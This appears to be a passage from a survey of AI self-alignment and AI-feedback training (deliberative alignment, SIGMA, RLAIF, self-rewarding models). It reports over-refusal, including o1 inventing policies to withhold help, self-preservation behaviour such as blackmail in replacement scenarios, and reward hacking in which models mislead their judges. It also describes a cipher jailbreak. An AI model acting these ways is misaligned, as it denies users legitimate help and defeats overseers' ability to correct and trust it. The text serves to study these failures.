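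Llama 2-Chat is a fairer comparison for Dromedary-2 than any model compared with the first Dromedary, because Meta trained it with RLHF from the same base model as Dromedary-2. The results were mixed, and there was no human evaluation. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations out of ten, Dromedary-2 scored 7.4 and Llama 2-Chat 6.9. Dromedary-2 had already scored 6.9 before reinforcement learning, so the lead came from the SALMON stage. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares each answer with one from Text-Davinci-003, Llama 2-Chat won 92.7% of comparisons and Dromedary-2 88.3%.

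The evidence on safety is weaker. When the researchers applied SALMON with harmlessness principles directly to the base model, its harmlessness score on the HHH evaluation rose from 0.91 to 0.93, against 0.95 for Llama 2-Chat. Each 0.02 difference amounts to about one test question. Sun and colleagues also claim that custom principles reduce false refusals, but their benchmark evidence is a rise in Llama 2-Chat's MT-Bench score from 6.88 to 6.95, and MT-Bench does not measure refusals.

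The SALMON paper's comparison table lists no human preference labels for Dromedary-2 and more than 1.4 million for Llama 2-Chat. But before the researchers trained the reward model on synthetic comparisons, they trained it on 160,000 human preferences published by Anthropic and 160,000 comparisons from a Stanford dataset. SALMON saved the work of collecting human labels for the new model's answers, but that does not support the paper's "definitive confirmation" that AI feedback can fully replace human feedback.

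### Deliberative alignment: reasoning from a remembered spec

SALMON gives its principles only to the reward model, so the assistant has to infer them from the reward model's scores. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach an assistant its rules directly, which it then recalls in its written reasoning before it answers. OpenAI used this method for o1 and the reasoning models that followed.

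OpenAI first trained a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data. For each safety prompt, it then added the relevant part of its safety policy to the model's instructions and had the model reason and answer. A reward model with access to the policy filtered the results. OpenAI then removed the policy from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the answers and the reasoning, which still referred to the policy. Finally, it trained the model with reinforcement learning, again using a reward model that could read the policy.

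Deliberative alignment also teaches the model to state the rules and work from them, because it keeps the model's reasoning, which Self-Align deleted along with the principles. In OpenAI's example, a user asks in a simple letter-substitution cipher how to take payments that the police cannot trace, and tells the model not to print the decoded message. o1 decodes the request in its reasoning, recalls that the policy forbids helping people break the law, identifies the cipher as a trick and refuses.

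In the o1 system card, OpenAI (2024) reported that 92% of o1's answers to a set of difficult harmful requests were safe, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o, which answers without a long chain of reasoning. OpenAI also reported that o1 did much better than GPT-4o on StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak benchmark, when it counted only the most effective 10% of attack techniques for each prompt. For the later models o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported safe-answer rates on StrongREJECT of 97% and 96%, compared with 97% for o1.

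The effect on over-refusal is less consistent. XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous. o1 answered 94% of them and GPT-4o 92.4%, a difference of about four prompts. On harmless requests that combined text and images, the share answered doubled from 48% to 96%, while the share of safe answers to harmful ones fell from 99% to 96%. OpenAI's *o3 mini system card* reports that o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, scored 88% on XSTest, the same as GPT-4o. GPT-4o's score differs by four points between the two system cards, so small differences on this test mean little.

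These comparisons also don't isolate the effect of safety training, because o1 and GPT-4o differ in their general reasoning training too. A model that thinks before answering might resist many tricks without having learned any safety policy.

A model working from memory can recall a rule that does not exist. OpenAI used GPT-4o to look for deception in 102,443 responses from o1-preview, an early version of o1. It flagged 180, and in 91 of those the model had invented a policy and withheld information because of it. In one case, the model refused to write a student a study plan for a university application, reasoning that this would be a form of academic "doping". The 91 cases are less than 0.1% of the responses, but they are not a count of all invented rules, because GPT-4o flagged only responses that looked deceptive.

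The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, accepts that the method works well against current jailbreaks but doubts how far the results extend. People designed those jailbreaks for models that do not reason about policies, so attackers may find new ones that target the reasoning. His more serious objection is to letting a model judge its own outputs during training, because if the starting model misunderstands the rules or has goals that conflict with them, training may entrench the fault. Human checks at the end catch only the faults people can recognise.

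*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes the unsafe behaviour that remains in such models to the base model. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) found that recent frontier models still fell short when one answer had to satisfy both safety rules and rules about other behaviour.

### SIGMA: one model in every role

Several 2026 projects extend deliberative alignment. One adds past cases to the written rules, STAR-S has a model teach itself to reason about safety rules, and SpecAlign generates training data from a specification. Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) write in *SIGMA* that these projects still depend on supplied prompts, a stronger model or a separately trained reward model. An earlier method, SAO (2025), had one model write the prompts, answers and preferences, but it was meant to improve general chat quality.

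SIGMA, from Apple and Johns Hopkins University, applies the same idea to safety. The researchers supplied a model spec, a list of subject areas and threats, and the instructions for each step. Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, then wrote the dilemmas, checked them, answered them and graded the answers that became its training data.

The process starts with 12 domains, such as medicine, creative writing and national security, and three kinds of threat: a user with bad intentions, an instruction planted in a document or tool, and the model's own temptation to avoid oversight or protect its goals. For each threat, Qwen proposes contrasts between an honest action and a tempting alternative, and turns each into a short scenario. A separate call to Qwen then removes weak or repetitive scenarios, leaving 935.

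Qwen then tried eight times to turn each scenario into a pair of training tasks, aiming each attempt at one section of the spec. The two tasks in a pair are almost identical except for one fact that changes the right course of action. In the paper's example, an AI research assistant manages data for an ecology project. A scientist asks it to combine old and new measurements, and the project lead approves. In one version, the lead says the assistant may keep the old data for future queries. In the other, the lead approves a single analysis but not keeping the data afterward. The assistant's searches run faster when it keeps old data, so it has a reason to ignore the limit.

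The pairs are meant to keep a model from learning that anything that looks like a safety problem calls for caution. If the lead has allowed keeping the data, an assistant that deletes it "to be safe" fails.

For each task Qwen also writes a rubric of five to eight pass-or-fail criteria, a good answer and two bad ones. It submits the pair through a tool that runs three checks, with Qwen as the judge in each:

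- **Consistency:** the good answer must pass the whole rubric, and the bad answers must fail the criteria they were written to fail.
- **Agreement with the spec:** neither the rubric nor the good answer may contradict it.
- **Difficulty:** Qwen attempts the tasks without seeing the spec, and must fail at least one criterion.

If a pair fails, Qwen receives an explanation and tries again until its budget runs out. The 7,480 attempts yielded 7,137 accepted pairs, or 14,274 tasks.

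### Scoring an answer

Two scores determine the reward for an answer. The rubric score is the share of criteria that the answer meets. The spec score is the share of relevant spec sections that it follows, out of 11 that Qwen considers one at a time. Reinforcement learning uses their product:

$$R = R_{\text{rubric}} \times R_{\text{spec}}.$$

The version of the ecology task that forbids retention has six criteria. Suppose that eight sections of the spec are relevant, and that Qwen gives these three answers:

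| Answer | Rubric | Spec | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the data, but suggests no route for future requests | 5/6 | 8/8 | 0.83 |
| Meets every criterion, but misleads the scientist about the results | 6/6 | 7/8 | 0.88 |
| Keeps the data to speed up later searches | 2/6 | 6/8 | 0.25 |

Reinforcement learning samples eight answers to each task and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. In this invented case, it would slightly favour the misleading answer over the honest but incomplete one. The formula also gives every criterion equal weight, although the rubric marks deleting the data as essential and the suggestion for future requests as optional.

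The SFT version of SIGMA is stricter. Qwen writes 16 answers to each task with the spec in its prompt, citing the relevant passages in its reasoning. The researchers discard any answer that breaches the spec and use the remaining answer with the best rubric score as the training example. They would therefore choose the incomplete answer over the misleading one, if Qwen detected the breach. As in deliberative alignment, they then delete the spec from the prompt and train on both the reasoning and the answer.

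SFT and reinforcement learning are alternatives here. Each starts from the original Qwen model, whereas OpenAI used one after the other.

### What the training changed

The main test was the agentic misalignment evaluation, in which an email agent faces replacement. Zhang and colleagues ran the blackmail, leaking and murder scenarios 300 times each, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. They also used AgentHarm, which has 176 harmful requests that require tools, such as web searches or email, and 176 harmless counterparts. Its harm score measures how far the model carries out the harmful ones. InstrumentalEval, with 76 scenarios, measures how often a model pursues goals such as avoiding shutdown.

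| Training, all from Qwen 3.6-27B | Agentic misalignment (%) | AgentHarm, harm score | AgentHarm, score on harmless tasks | InstrumentalEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 22.6 | 76.6 | 56.6 |
| STAR-1 | 27.2 | 16.3 | 65.3 | 52.6 |
| Constitutional AI, SFT stage only | 35.3 | 26.0 | 78.3 | 50.0 |
| Deliberative alignment, SFT | 11.6 | 15.5 | 71.8 | 22.4 |
| SIGMA, SFT | 3.8 | 14.8 | 76.7 | 19.7 |
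| Deliberative alignment, reinforcement learning | 25.1 | 16.4 | 74.8 | 36.8 |
| SIGMA, reinforcement learning | 9.0 | 14.9 | 76.9 | 28.9 |

The fall from 79.1% to 3.8% came from training on written dilemmas in which Qwen never operated an inbox or a tool. Most of it does not depend on SIGMA's new parts, because the deliberative alignment baseline, which used simpler prompts that Qwen also wrote, achieved about 90% of it. On AgentHarm's harm score and InstrumentalEval, the differences between SIGMA's SFT version and this baseline are well within the margins of error. SIGMA's clear advantage is on the office scenarios. It may also preserve more ability on harmless AgentHarm tasks, where it scored five points higher, though the margins overlap there too.

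SIGMA's baselines were weaker than they could have been. The Constitutional AI baseline used only the critique-and-revision stage and left out reinforcement learning, which had put the original method ahead of RLHF. The deliberative alignment baseline trained on one unfiltered answer per prompt, while SIGMA chose the best of 16, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of better tasks from the effect of better selection. The STAR-1 baseline had only about 1,900 examples, created with supervision from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. No baseline used RLHF with new human labels.

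The misalignment rate of SIGMA's SFT version did not fall steadily as training data was added. It was 9.8% with one attempt per scenario, 1.1% with two, 3.3% with four and 3.8% with the full eight. An eighth of the data was enough for most of the improvement. The paper's margins of error for the main result, about one point either way, cover repeated runs of the same three scenarios, so they don't show how the model would behave in other scenarios.

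The model showed little sign of over-refusal. It refused three of 250 harmless XSTest prompts before training, two after SFT and four after reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues describe general ability as stable, although SFT slightly lowered some scores. Accuracy fell from 85.2% to 82.0% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 86.8% to 84.7% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. After reinforcement learning, these scores rose to 84.2% and 87.0%, but strict compliance on an instruction-following test was 88.4%, down from 91.5%.

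### Which parts of SIGMA matter

Reinforcement learning with the spec score as the only reward left the AgentHarm harm score at 26.7, slightly worse than before training. Using the rubric score alone lowered it to 16.1 but did little to reduce agentic misalignment. Only multiplying the two scores together reduced both the harm score and agentic misalignment.

The deliberative alignment baseline for reinforcement learning also used the spec score alone, but on the simpler prompts. It did better than SIGMA's tasks on AgentHarm (a harm score of 16.4 against 26.7) but worse on agentic misalignment (25.1% against 16.0%). SIGMA's tasks were therefore not better training material in general, and on harmful requests they helped only when combined with their rubrics.

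Checking and revising the tasks mattered too. The researchers trained another model on the first valid draft of each pair, written before Qwen had received any feedback. Agentic misalignment rose from 9.0% to 20.3%, entirely because blackmail rose from 26.7% to 61.0%. The AgentHarm harm score barely changed.

The content of the spec affected the balance between safety and usefulness. A spec with only the safety and ethics chapters reduced misalignment most, but the score on harmless AgentHarm tasks fell from 76.6 to 66.8. A spec with only the helpfulness chapter did not reduce AgentHarm's harm score or InstrumentalEval's rate. Reducing the principles to their titles weakened the effect, while replacing explanations of values with more detailed rules made little difference. In these trials, the researchers changed the spec only when Qwen wrote and selected its answers. The tasks still came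 from the full spec, so the experiment probably understates how much the spec's content matters.

The gains also depend on the models reasoning before they answer. With reasoning switched off, the SFT model's rate of agentic misalignment rose from 3.8% to 38.4%, and the reinforcement learning model's rose from 9.0% to 32.5%. Both rates were still well below the original model's 84.0% without reasoning. In a sample of its reasoning, the SFT model cited sections of the spec by number, although the spec was no longer in its prompt. Some of these citations also appeared in its answer to the user. The reinforcement learning model reached a similar conclusion without mentioning the spec.

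### How far is this self-improvement?

"Self-improvement" is a fair label for SIGMA insofar as no person or stronger model graded Qwen's answers during training, and outside models judged the main safety tests. But SIGMA began with an assistant that earlier post-training had already taught to reason, write code and judge whether an answer followed a rule. It therefore cannot show whether a base model could acquire those abilities without outside feedback.

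Qwen could also follow the spec before training. In a pilot, the researchers put the spec in Qwen's prompt and gave it a sample of the simpler tasks, and every answer passed Qwen's own check. Much of SIGMA's effect may therefore be that Qwen follows the spec without having it in the prompt. The reported results omit an obvious comparison with the original model given the spec in its prompt during the office scenarios.

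People supplied the values in the spec. The researchers adapted it from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and a "value-augmented" spec in *Model Spec Midtraining*, then added the chapter on helpfulness. The spec requires the model to be honest with the people in charge even if this leads to its shutdown. One of the three threats in the task instructions is a model that protects its goals or avoids oversight. The office scenarios test the same conflict in a different format, so they differ less from the training than "out of distribution" suggests.

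The scenarios had also been public since 2025, and Qwen 3.6-27B was released in April 2026, so its training text may have included discussions of the blackmail test. Familiarity alone did not make the original model behave well, as its 79.1% rate shows, and it cannot easily explain why SIGMA did better than baselines built on the same model. But SIGMA's training might have made Qwen better at recognizing such tests, which Zhang and colleagues leave to future work. Results on new scenarios written after the model's release would be stronger evidence.

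The researchers ran only one round. They suggest that the improved model could design better tasks for a second round, which would be a harder test of self-improvement. Each round would also reinforce Qwen's interpretation of the spec, including any mistakes, and the same model would be checking for those mistakes.

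## Can a model's judgement replace human feedback?

SIGMA's baselines included no version of Qwen trained on new human labels. A fair test of AI judgement needs two training runs that differ only in whether humans or a model chose between the answers.

### Human and AI labels on the same answers

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) ran such a test at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They used pairs of Reddit post summaries that people had already compared, and pairs of conversational replies from which people had picked the more helpful or the less harmful one. They trained one reward model on these human choices and another on the choices that PaLM 2 L, a large Google model, made between the same answers. They then used each reward model to train a much smaller model, PaLM 2 XS, and had people judge the results.

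| Human evaluation | SFT only | RLHF | RLAIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the SFT model's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the SFT model's | – | 64% | 63% |
| Replies rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons with RLHF, RLAIF won 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpfulness, and neither result differs significantly from a tie. Both methods made the summaries longer, and people tend to prefer longer summaries. After a correction for length, the win rates over the SFT model fell to 61% for RLHF and 59% for RLAIF. Length therefore accounted for much of the apparent improvement on summaries, but the two kinds of feedback remained about equal. RLAIF still led on harmlessness after the correction, 91% to 78%. However, the human harmlessness labels came from an earlier Anthropic project, whose annotators may have understood harm differently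 from Google's evaluators.

RLAIF did this well even though its reward model was worse at predicting people's choices. On helpfulness, the RLAIF reward model matched held-out human labels 67.8% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the one trained on human labels. Agreement with annotators therefore doesn't reliably predict how useful a reward model will be in training.

Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. For summaries, using both kinds of label worked no better than using human labels alone.

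Larger labelling models were much more accurate. On summaries, PaLM 2 L agreed with people 78.0% of the time, while PaLM 2 XS agreed only 62.7% of the time. When the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries, the small model chose the same position again in 56% of cases, usually the second. They therefore averaged its preferences over both orders, as Sun and colleagues did for SALMON. If the model gave summary A a probability of 0.2 when A came first and 0.9 when A came second, the average of 0.55 would slightly favour A.

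Even these weak labels were useful. A PaLM 2 XS model trained on labels from another PaLM 2 XS model beat the SFT model 68% of the time on summaries. In a further test on helpfulness, PaLM 2 XS replaced the reward model and scored answers from 1 to 10 during training. The judge was identical to the starting model, yet the trained model beat that starting model in 66% of comparisons. This is the paper's best evidence that a model can improve through its own judgement.

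### Learning from the judge's answers instead

In Lee and colleagues' main experiment, the judge was much larger than the model being trained. A judge like that can also write good answers, which the smaller model could copy. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) tested whether copying such answers would work as well as learning from the judge's feedback.

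Many open models of the time were trained with SFT on GPT-3.5's answers and then on GPT-4's preferences. Sharma and colleagues reproduced this with several base models, using a tenth of the prompts for SFT and the rest for DPO. The feedback stage often raised win rates by more than ten percentage points. But SFT alone, on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts, worked as well or better. When GPT-4 also wrote the SFT answers for the two-stage method, its feedback added little or nothing. The results were similar when Claude wrote the answers and gave the feedback.

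The test should have favoured AI feedback, because the model that supplied the training preferences also judged the final answers, using the same instructions. Sharma and colleagues argue that feedback fell short because it can only reinforce answers that the student already produces. In a simulation, the teacher's answers ranked around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Feedback improved the student, but copying the teacher improved it more. Feedback is more useful once some of the student's answers are better than the teacher's.

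When a strong judge improves a weak model, much of the gain may therefore come from access to the stronger model rather than from the feedback itself. This does not contradict Lee and colleagues' comparison, in which both reward models trained the same starting model. Sharma and colleagues warn against applying their conclusion to RLHF. People find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one, so human comparisons can teach things that human-written examples do not.

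### Dividing the work between people and models

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as low-noise and high-bias. Noise is easier to remove than bias. If annotators err independently and each is right 70% of the time, a majority of 11 will be right 92% of the time. Asking one model 11 times would mostly repeat its mistakes. In *TaP* (2025), different language models agreed with one another on more than 90% of comparisons, while people agreed on nearly 80%. The models may be more accurate, or they may share mistakes.

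Human judgements are more biased than the term "low-bias" suggests. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites evidence that people reward answers that agree with them and that human and AI judges share several biases. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), scores for individual answers contradicted direct rankings in 60% of comparisons, for both people and AI. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review that found most major RLHF papers do not report how often their annotators agreed, so the human standard that AI labels have to meet is often unknown.

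Several recent projects combine human and AI labels. *RLTHF* (2025) trains a reward model on a language model's labels, then uses the reward model's scores to find examples that the language model probably mislabelled. People label only those examples. The method matched the quality of full human annotation with less than half the human work. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people and AI judges guided by human labels curated 26 million comparisons. A 1.7-billion-parameter reward model trained on these comparisons outscored the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model on average across seven benchmarks.

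### Self-rewarding training

In most of these experiments the judge stays fixed, which limits how much the model can learn from it. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used the model being trained as the judge, so that its responses and its judgements could improve together.

Yuan and colleagues began by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 2 70B base model on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. The model wrote the scoring examples itself, but the researchers kept only those that ranked answers in the same order as people had.

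In each round, the model writes four answers to each new prompt. It gives each answer three scores out of five and averages them. The best and worst answers form a preference pair, unless their scores are equal. DPO on these pairs produces the next model, which then writes and scores its own answers. The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942.

| Model | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with people's rankings | MT-Bench score |
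|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers only | not reported | 65.1% | 6.85 |
| SFT on answers and scoring | 9.94% | 78.7% | 6.78 |
| After one round of self-reward | 15.38% | 80.4% | 7.01 |
| After two rounds | 20.44% | 81.7% | 7.25 |

The model became a better judge mainly because of the human rankings. The scoring examples built from those rankings raised its agreement with people by 13.6 points, and the two rounds of self-reward added only three more.

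The win rate rose by about five points in each round with no sign of levelling off, though Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off eventually. But GPT-4 was the judge in this test, and the final model's answers were 2.3 times as long as those of the model before self-reward. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote each one, and saw the same trend. Mathematics and logic improved little, and accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 57.5% to 53.1%. The researchers did not test safety.

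### Why the gains level off

A simplified version of the loop shows how self-reward can run out of new information. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses training in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it. Under the usual objective, with a penalty of weight $\beta$ for moving away from the current model, the best next model is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

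Each round of training strengthens whichever answer the model already favours, right or wrong. Suppose that $\beta = 1$ and a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.4. After two rounds, the right answer has a probability of 0.84. But if the model starts with 0.4 on the right answer, two rounds reduce it to 0.16. Progress stops once nearly all the probability is on one answer. A written judgement is less circular than this training, because a model can notice a mistake when it rereads its answer.

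In *EvoCoT* (2025), most models trained repeatedly on their own reasoning stopped improving after one or two rounds. Llama 3.1 8B improved slightly in the first round and then declined. The models did not score the reasoning they trained on. *Meta-Rewarding*, a follow-up to self-rewarding training, tries to keep the model improving as a judge by having it grade its own judgements as well as its answers, and learn from those grades. It also corrects for the model's preference for long answers (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, 2024).

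Another remedy is a small amount of outside information. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned mathematics by answering questions about whether its own solutions were correct. Accuracy rose at first, then dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that it would approve. Giving the model the correct answers to 1% of the prompts when it judged its solutions prevented the drop.

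### When a model learns to fool its judge

A similar failure occurs when the judge is a separate model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), using mathematics problems whose answers a computer could check. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was weaker than the model being trained and could solve only 66.7% of the test problems itself. Its feedback still raised the trained model's accuracy to 72.6%, but accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising.

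A weaker judge can therefore be used to train a model that surpasses it, but only for a while. The researchers in this experiment could tell when to stop because they had an answer key, which would not exist for open-ended questions or disputes about values.

Kenton and colleagues then had the same model play a critic, which argued against each solution before the judge decided. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level through much more training. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%. The debate worked only with a limit on the length of the critic's arguments. Without one, critics wrote more and more and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments.

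Using a larger judge, or one that reasons before scoring, does not necessarily stop models from learning to game it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a strong model label answers, trained smaller judges to imitate it, and used these judges to train other models. When the judges gave a score immediately, the trained models eventually earned high rewards for answers that the strong model rated poorly. Bigger judges only delayed this. Detailed scoring criteria made one judge more accurate, but the model trained with it still learned to game it.

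Judges that reasoned before scoring seemed to do much better, since the strong model also rated the results highly. But when the researchers read one small Llama model's answers, they found it refusing ordinary requests and adding text that misled the judges. This model scored 89.6% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, which put it above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. An independent AI judge is therefore not enough to validate training on AI feedback, and somebody also has to read the answers.

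Models can also game their judges in cruder ways. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a model that learned from its own checks inserted stray characters into its stories. In *RLSR* (2025), small judge models accepted misleading calculations, while GPT-4o did not. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) proposes screening judges before training to predict which flaws a model will exploit.

### Do judges favour their own answers?

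Many studies report that language models prefer their own writing, but a model may choose its own answer because that answer is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's score for its own answer with a reference score for the same answer. If the judge gives 8 and the reference is 7, only the extra point counts as bias.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) made a similar correction for medical questions. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing the models' names reduced the bias slightly, by about 8%, so hiding them is not much of a remedy. The bias varies widely between models. On Arena-Hard, *UDA* (2025) measured values from −38% to +90%, so some judges underrate themselves. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews evidence that judges also favour models from their own family.

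This bias matters most when a judge compares different models, as in the final evaluation of a training method. In self-rewarding training, the model wrote both answers, so a preference for its own work doesn't favor either one. It may still prefer the more familiar answer. *Who Judges Matters* cites research linking self-preference to how predictable a judge finds the text. A preference for predictable text would have much the same effect as the simplified reward above.

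### Small models as critics

Small models have sometimes been poor judges of harm. In *RLCD* (2023), an AI preference model with 7 billion parameters agreed with people about harmlessness 40.6% of the time, and one with 30 billion agreed 57.0% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

Smaller models have since become more capable, and *Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) repeated the Constitutional AI procedure with Llama 3-8B. The model first learned from GPT-4's answers how to follow instructions. It then critiqued and revised its own replies to harmful questions, which produced 10,000 training examples. Finally, it was trained with DPO on another 5,000 comparisons.

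| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, HEx-PHI harmful requests | 71% | 42% |
| MT-Bench, first question | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| MT-Bench, follow-up question | 5.28 | 4.28 |
| MT-Bench, average | 6.05 | 5.46 |

The attack success rate fell by 29 percentage points, a relative drop of about 41%. Helpfulness fell mostly on follow-up questions. The trained model also tended to end its answers by repeating polite phrases, which Zhang traced to repeated emojis carried into the training data from the model's revisions.

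Zhang concludes that self-improvement may emerge only in larger models, but the experiment cannot establish this because it included no larger model, and cleaning the revisions might have fixed the repetition. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether an 8-billion-parameter model can judge itself, because GPT-4o chose between the answers in the DPO stage.

Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested self-critique without further training. They disabled refusals in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model then answered 90 harmful requests, critiqued its answers and rewrote them. The two Llama-based models removed much of the harm. Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 often failed to identify it, and some critiques suggested ways to improve the harmful answer.

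The failures may be partly a result of how the researchers prepared the models, since disabling refusals may have damaged some models more than others. On a test of everyday moral judgement, Qwen's accuracy fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, while Llama's barely changed. Size alone does not explain the differences between the models, and neither does a lack of knowledge, because all four still did fairly well on multiple-choice safety questions.

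### How much human supervision is left?

The number of new human labels is a poor measure of how much a method depends on people, because models that have already learned from human feedback often write the prompts, supply example answers or act as judges.

| Experiment | Supplied directly by people | Supplied by other trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, RLAIF | Prompts and labelling instructions | A labelling model that had already learned to follow instructions |
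| Yuan and colleagues | 3,200 answers, and rankings used to select 1,630 scoring examples | New prompts from Llama 2-Chat, and Claude 2's help in deciding when to stop training |
| Zhang | Anthropic's principles and harmful questions | GPT-4's answers and GPT-4o's preferences |
| SIGMA | A model spec, subject areas and task instructions | Qwen's own earlier post-training |

A model's judgement can carry over human supervision from its earlier training. *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024) obtained good feedback from instructions as general as "best for humanity", but its judge was Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF. Baselines can inherit supervision too. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), the scoring examples for the self-rewarding baseline came from Llama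 3 70B Instruct. Pretraining methods can do the same. Safety Pretraining (2025), for example, relied on labels from GPT-4.

Developers can fairly claim to have aligned a new model without collecting many new labels. Few of these experiments test the much stronger claim that a model can learn good behaviour without human feedback. Dromedary, which was aligned using a few hundred lines of human writing, comes closer than most to testing it.

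### Are principles easier to inspect than labels?

Defenders of self-alignment can accept all this and reply that the form of human input matters as well as the amount. Anyone can read 16 principles and object to one of them, whereas the values in a million comparisons are hard to see. To identify the values in RLHF datasets, *Value Imprint* (2024) had to build a taxonomy of human values and classify the examples under it. Among the least represented values were civility and tolerance, and justice and rights.

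Written principles also make it easier to change whose judgement the model applies. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) argues that in Constitutional AI the model extends the judgement of whoever chose the principles, usually the designers. In a variation called Collective Constitutional AI, a representative group of people provides the principles, so the model extends the group's judgement instead. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) trains a separate preference model for each principle, which gives developers finer control and makes the reward easier to interpret.

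But people can't tell from reading a principle how a judge will apply it. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) warns that models can satisfy the wording of a criterion while violating its intent. Small changes in how the instructions are presented can also have a large effect on a judge's scores. Yuan and colleagues tested the same model as a judge with two sets of instructions, both using a five-point scale. Its agreement with human rankings was 65.1% when the instructions awarded points for separate qualities and 26.6% when they described five levels of quality. Both sets would have looked reasonable to a reader, and the human rankings were needed to show that one worked badly.

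## How are human preferences built into pretraining?

Pretraining with human feedback (PHF) builds preferences into the text a model learns from, whereas self-alignment applies them after the model has learned language. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) named the approach in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* and compared five versions of it.

Korbak and colleagues introduced human preferences during pretraining because large models tend to retain what they learn at that stage, so fine-tuning has to work against existing behavior. Developers could instead remove objectionable text before training, but earlier studies had found that filtering weakens a model and can make some social biases worse. The team therefore looked for ways to leave objectionable text in the corpus without teaching the model to write it.

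### Five ways to use the scores

PHF divides a document $x$ into segments $x^1, \dots, x^n$, which are sentences in ordinary text and lines in code. An automatic scorer gives each segment a reward $R(x^i)$, which is higher for more acceptable text. Standard pretraining ignores the reward and maximises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{standard}}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i}),$$

where $x^{<i}$ is everything before segment $i$. This is the usual next-token objective, with the tokens grouped into segments.

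Filtering keeps the standard objective but discards any document whose average reward does not exceed a threshold $t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{filter}}(x) = \begin{cases} \log \pi_\theta(x) & \text{if } \frac{1}{n}\sum_i R(x^i) > t, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The filtered model made several passes over the remaining documents, so it trained on as many tokens as the others.

Conditional training keeps every document and puts a label $c^i$ in front of each segment. The label is a "good" token if $R(x^i) \ge t$ and a "bad" token otherwise. The model then learns to predict the labelled text:

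$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cond}}(x) = \log \pi_\theta(c^1, x^1, \dots, c^n, x^n).$$

Unlikelihood training uses the standard objective for good segments and lowers the probability of every token in bad ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}(x) = \sum_{i:\,R(x^i)>t} \log \pi_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i}) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{i:\,R(x^i)\le t}\; \sum_{j} \log\big(1-\pi_\theta(x^i_j \mid x^{<i}, x^i_{<j})\big).$$

Here $x^i_j$ is token $j$ of segment $i$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the second term. A token in a bad segment contributes −2.3 if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, but only −0.11 if the probability is 0.1. The penalty is therefore largest for the most predictable tokens, which in an insulting sentence include harmless words such as "the".

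Reward-weighted regression has no threshold. It gives each segment a weight that grows with its reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RWR}}(x) = \sum_{i} \log \pi_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i})\, \exp\!\big(R(x^i)/\beta\big).$$

A smaller $\beta$ makes the weights differ more. In the toxicity experiments, rewards ranged from −1 to 0 and $\beta$ was 1, so weights ranged from 0.37 to 1. The most toxic sentence possible still counted for more than a third as much as a completely non-toxic one, which may help explain why this method changed the model's behaviour so little.

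Advantage-weighted regression compares the reward with what the model expected. An extra output on the model estimates the reward at each token, written $V_\theta(x^i_j)$, and the weight depends on the advantage $A(x^i_j) = R(x^i) - V_\theta(x^i_j)$:

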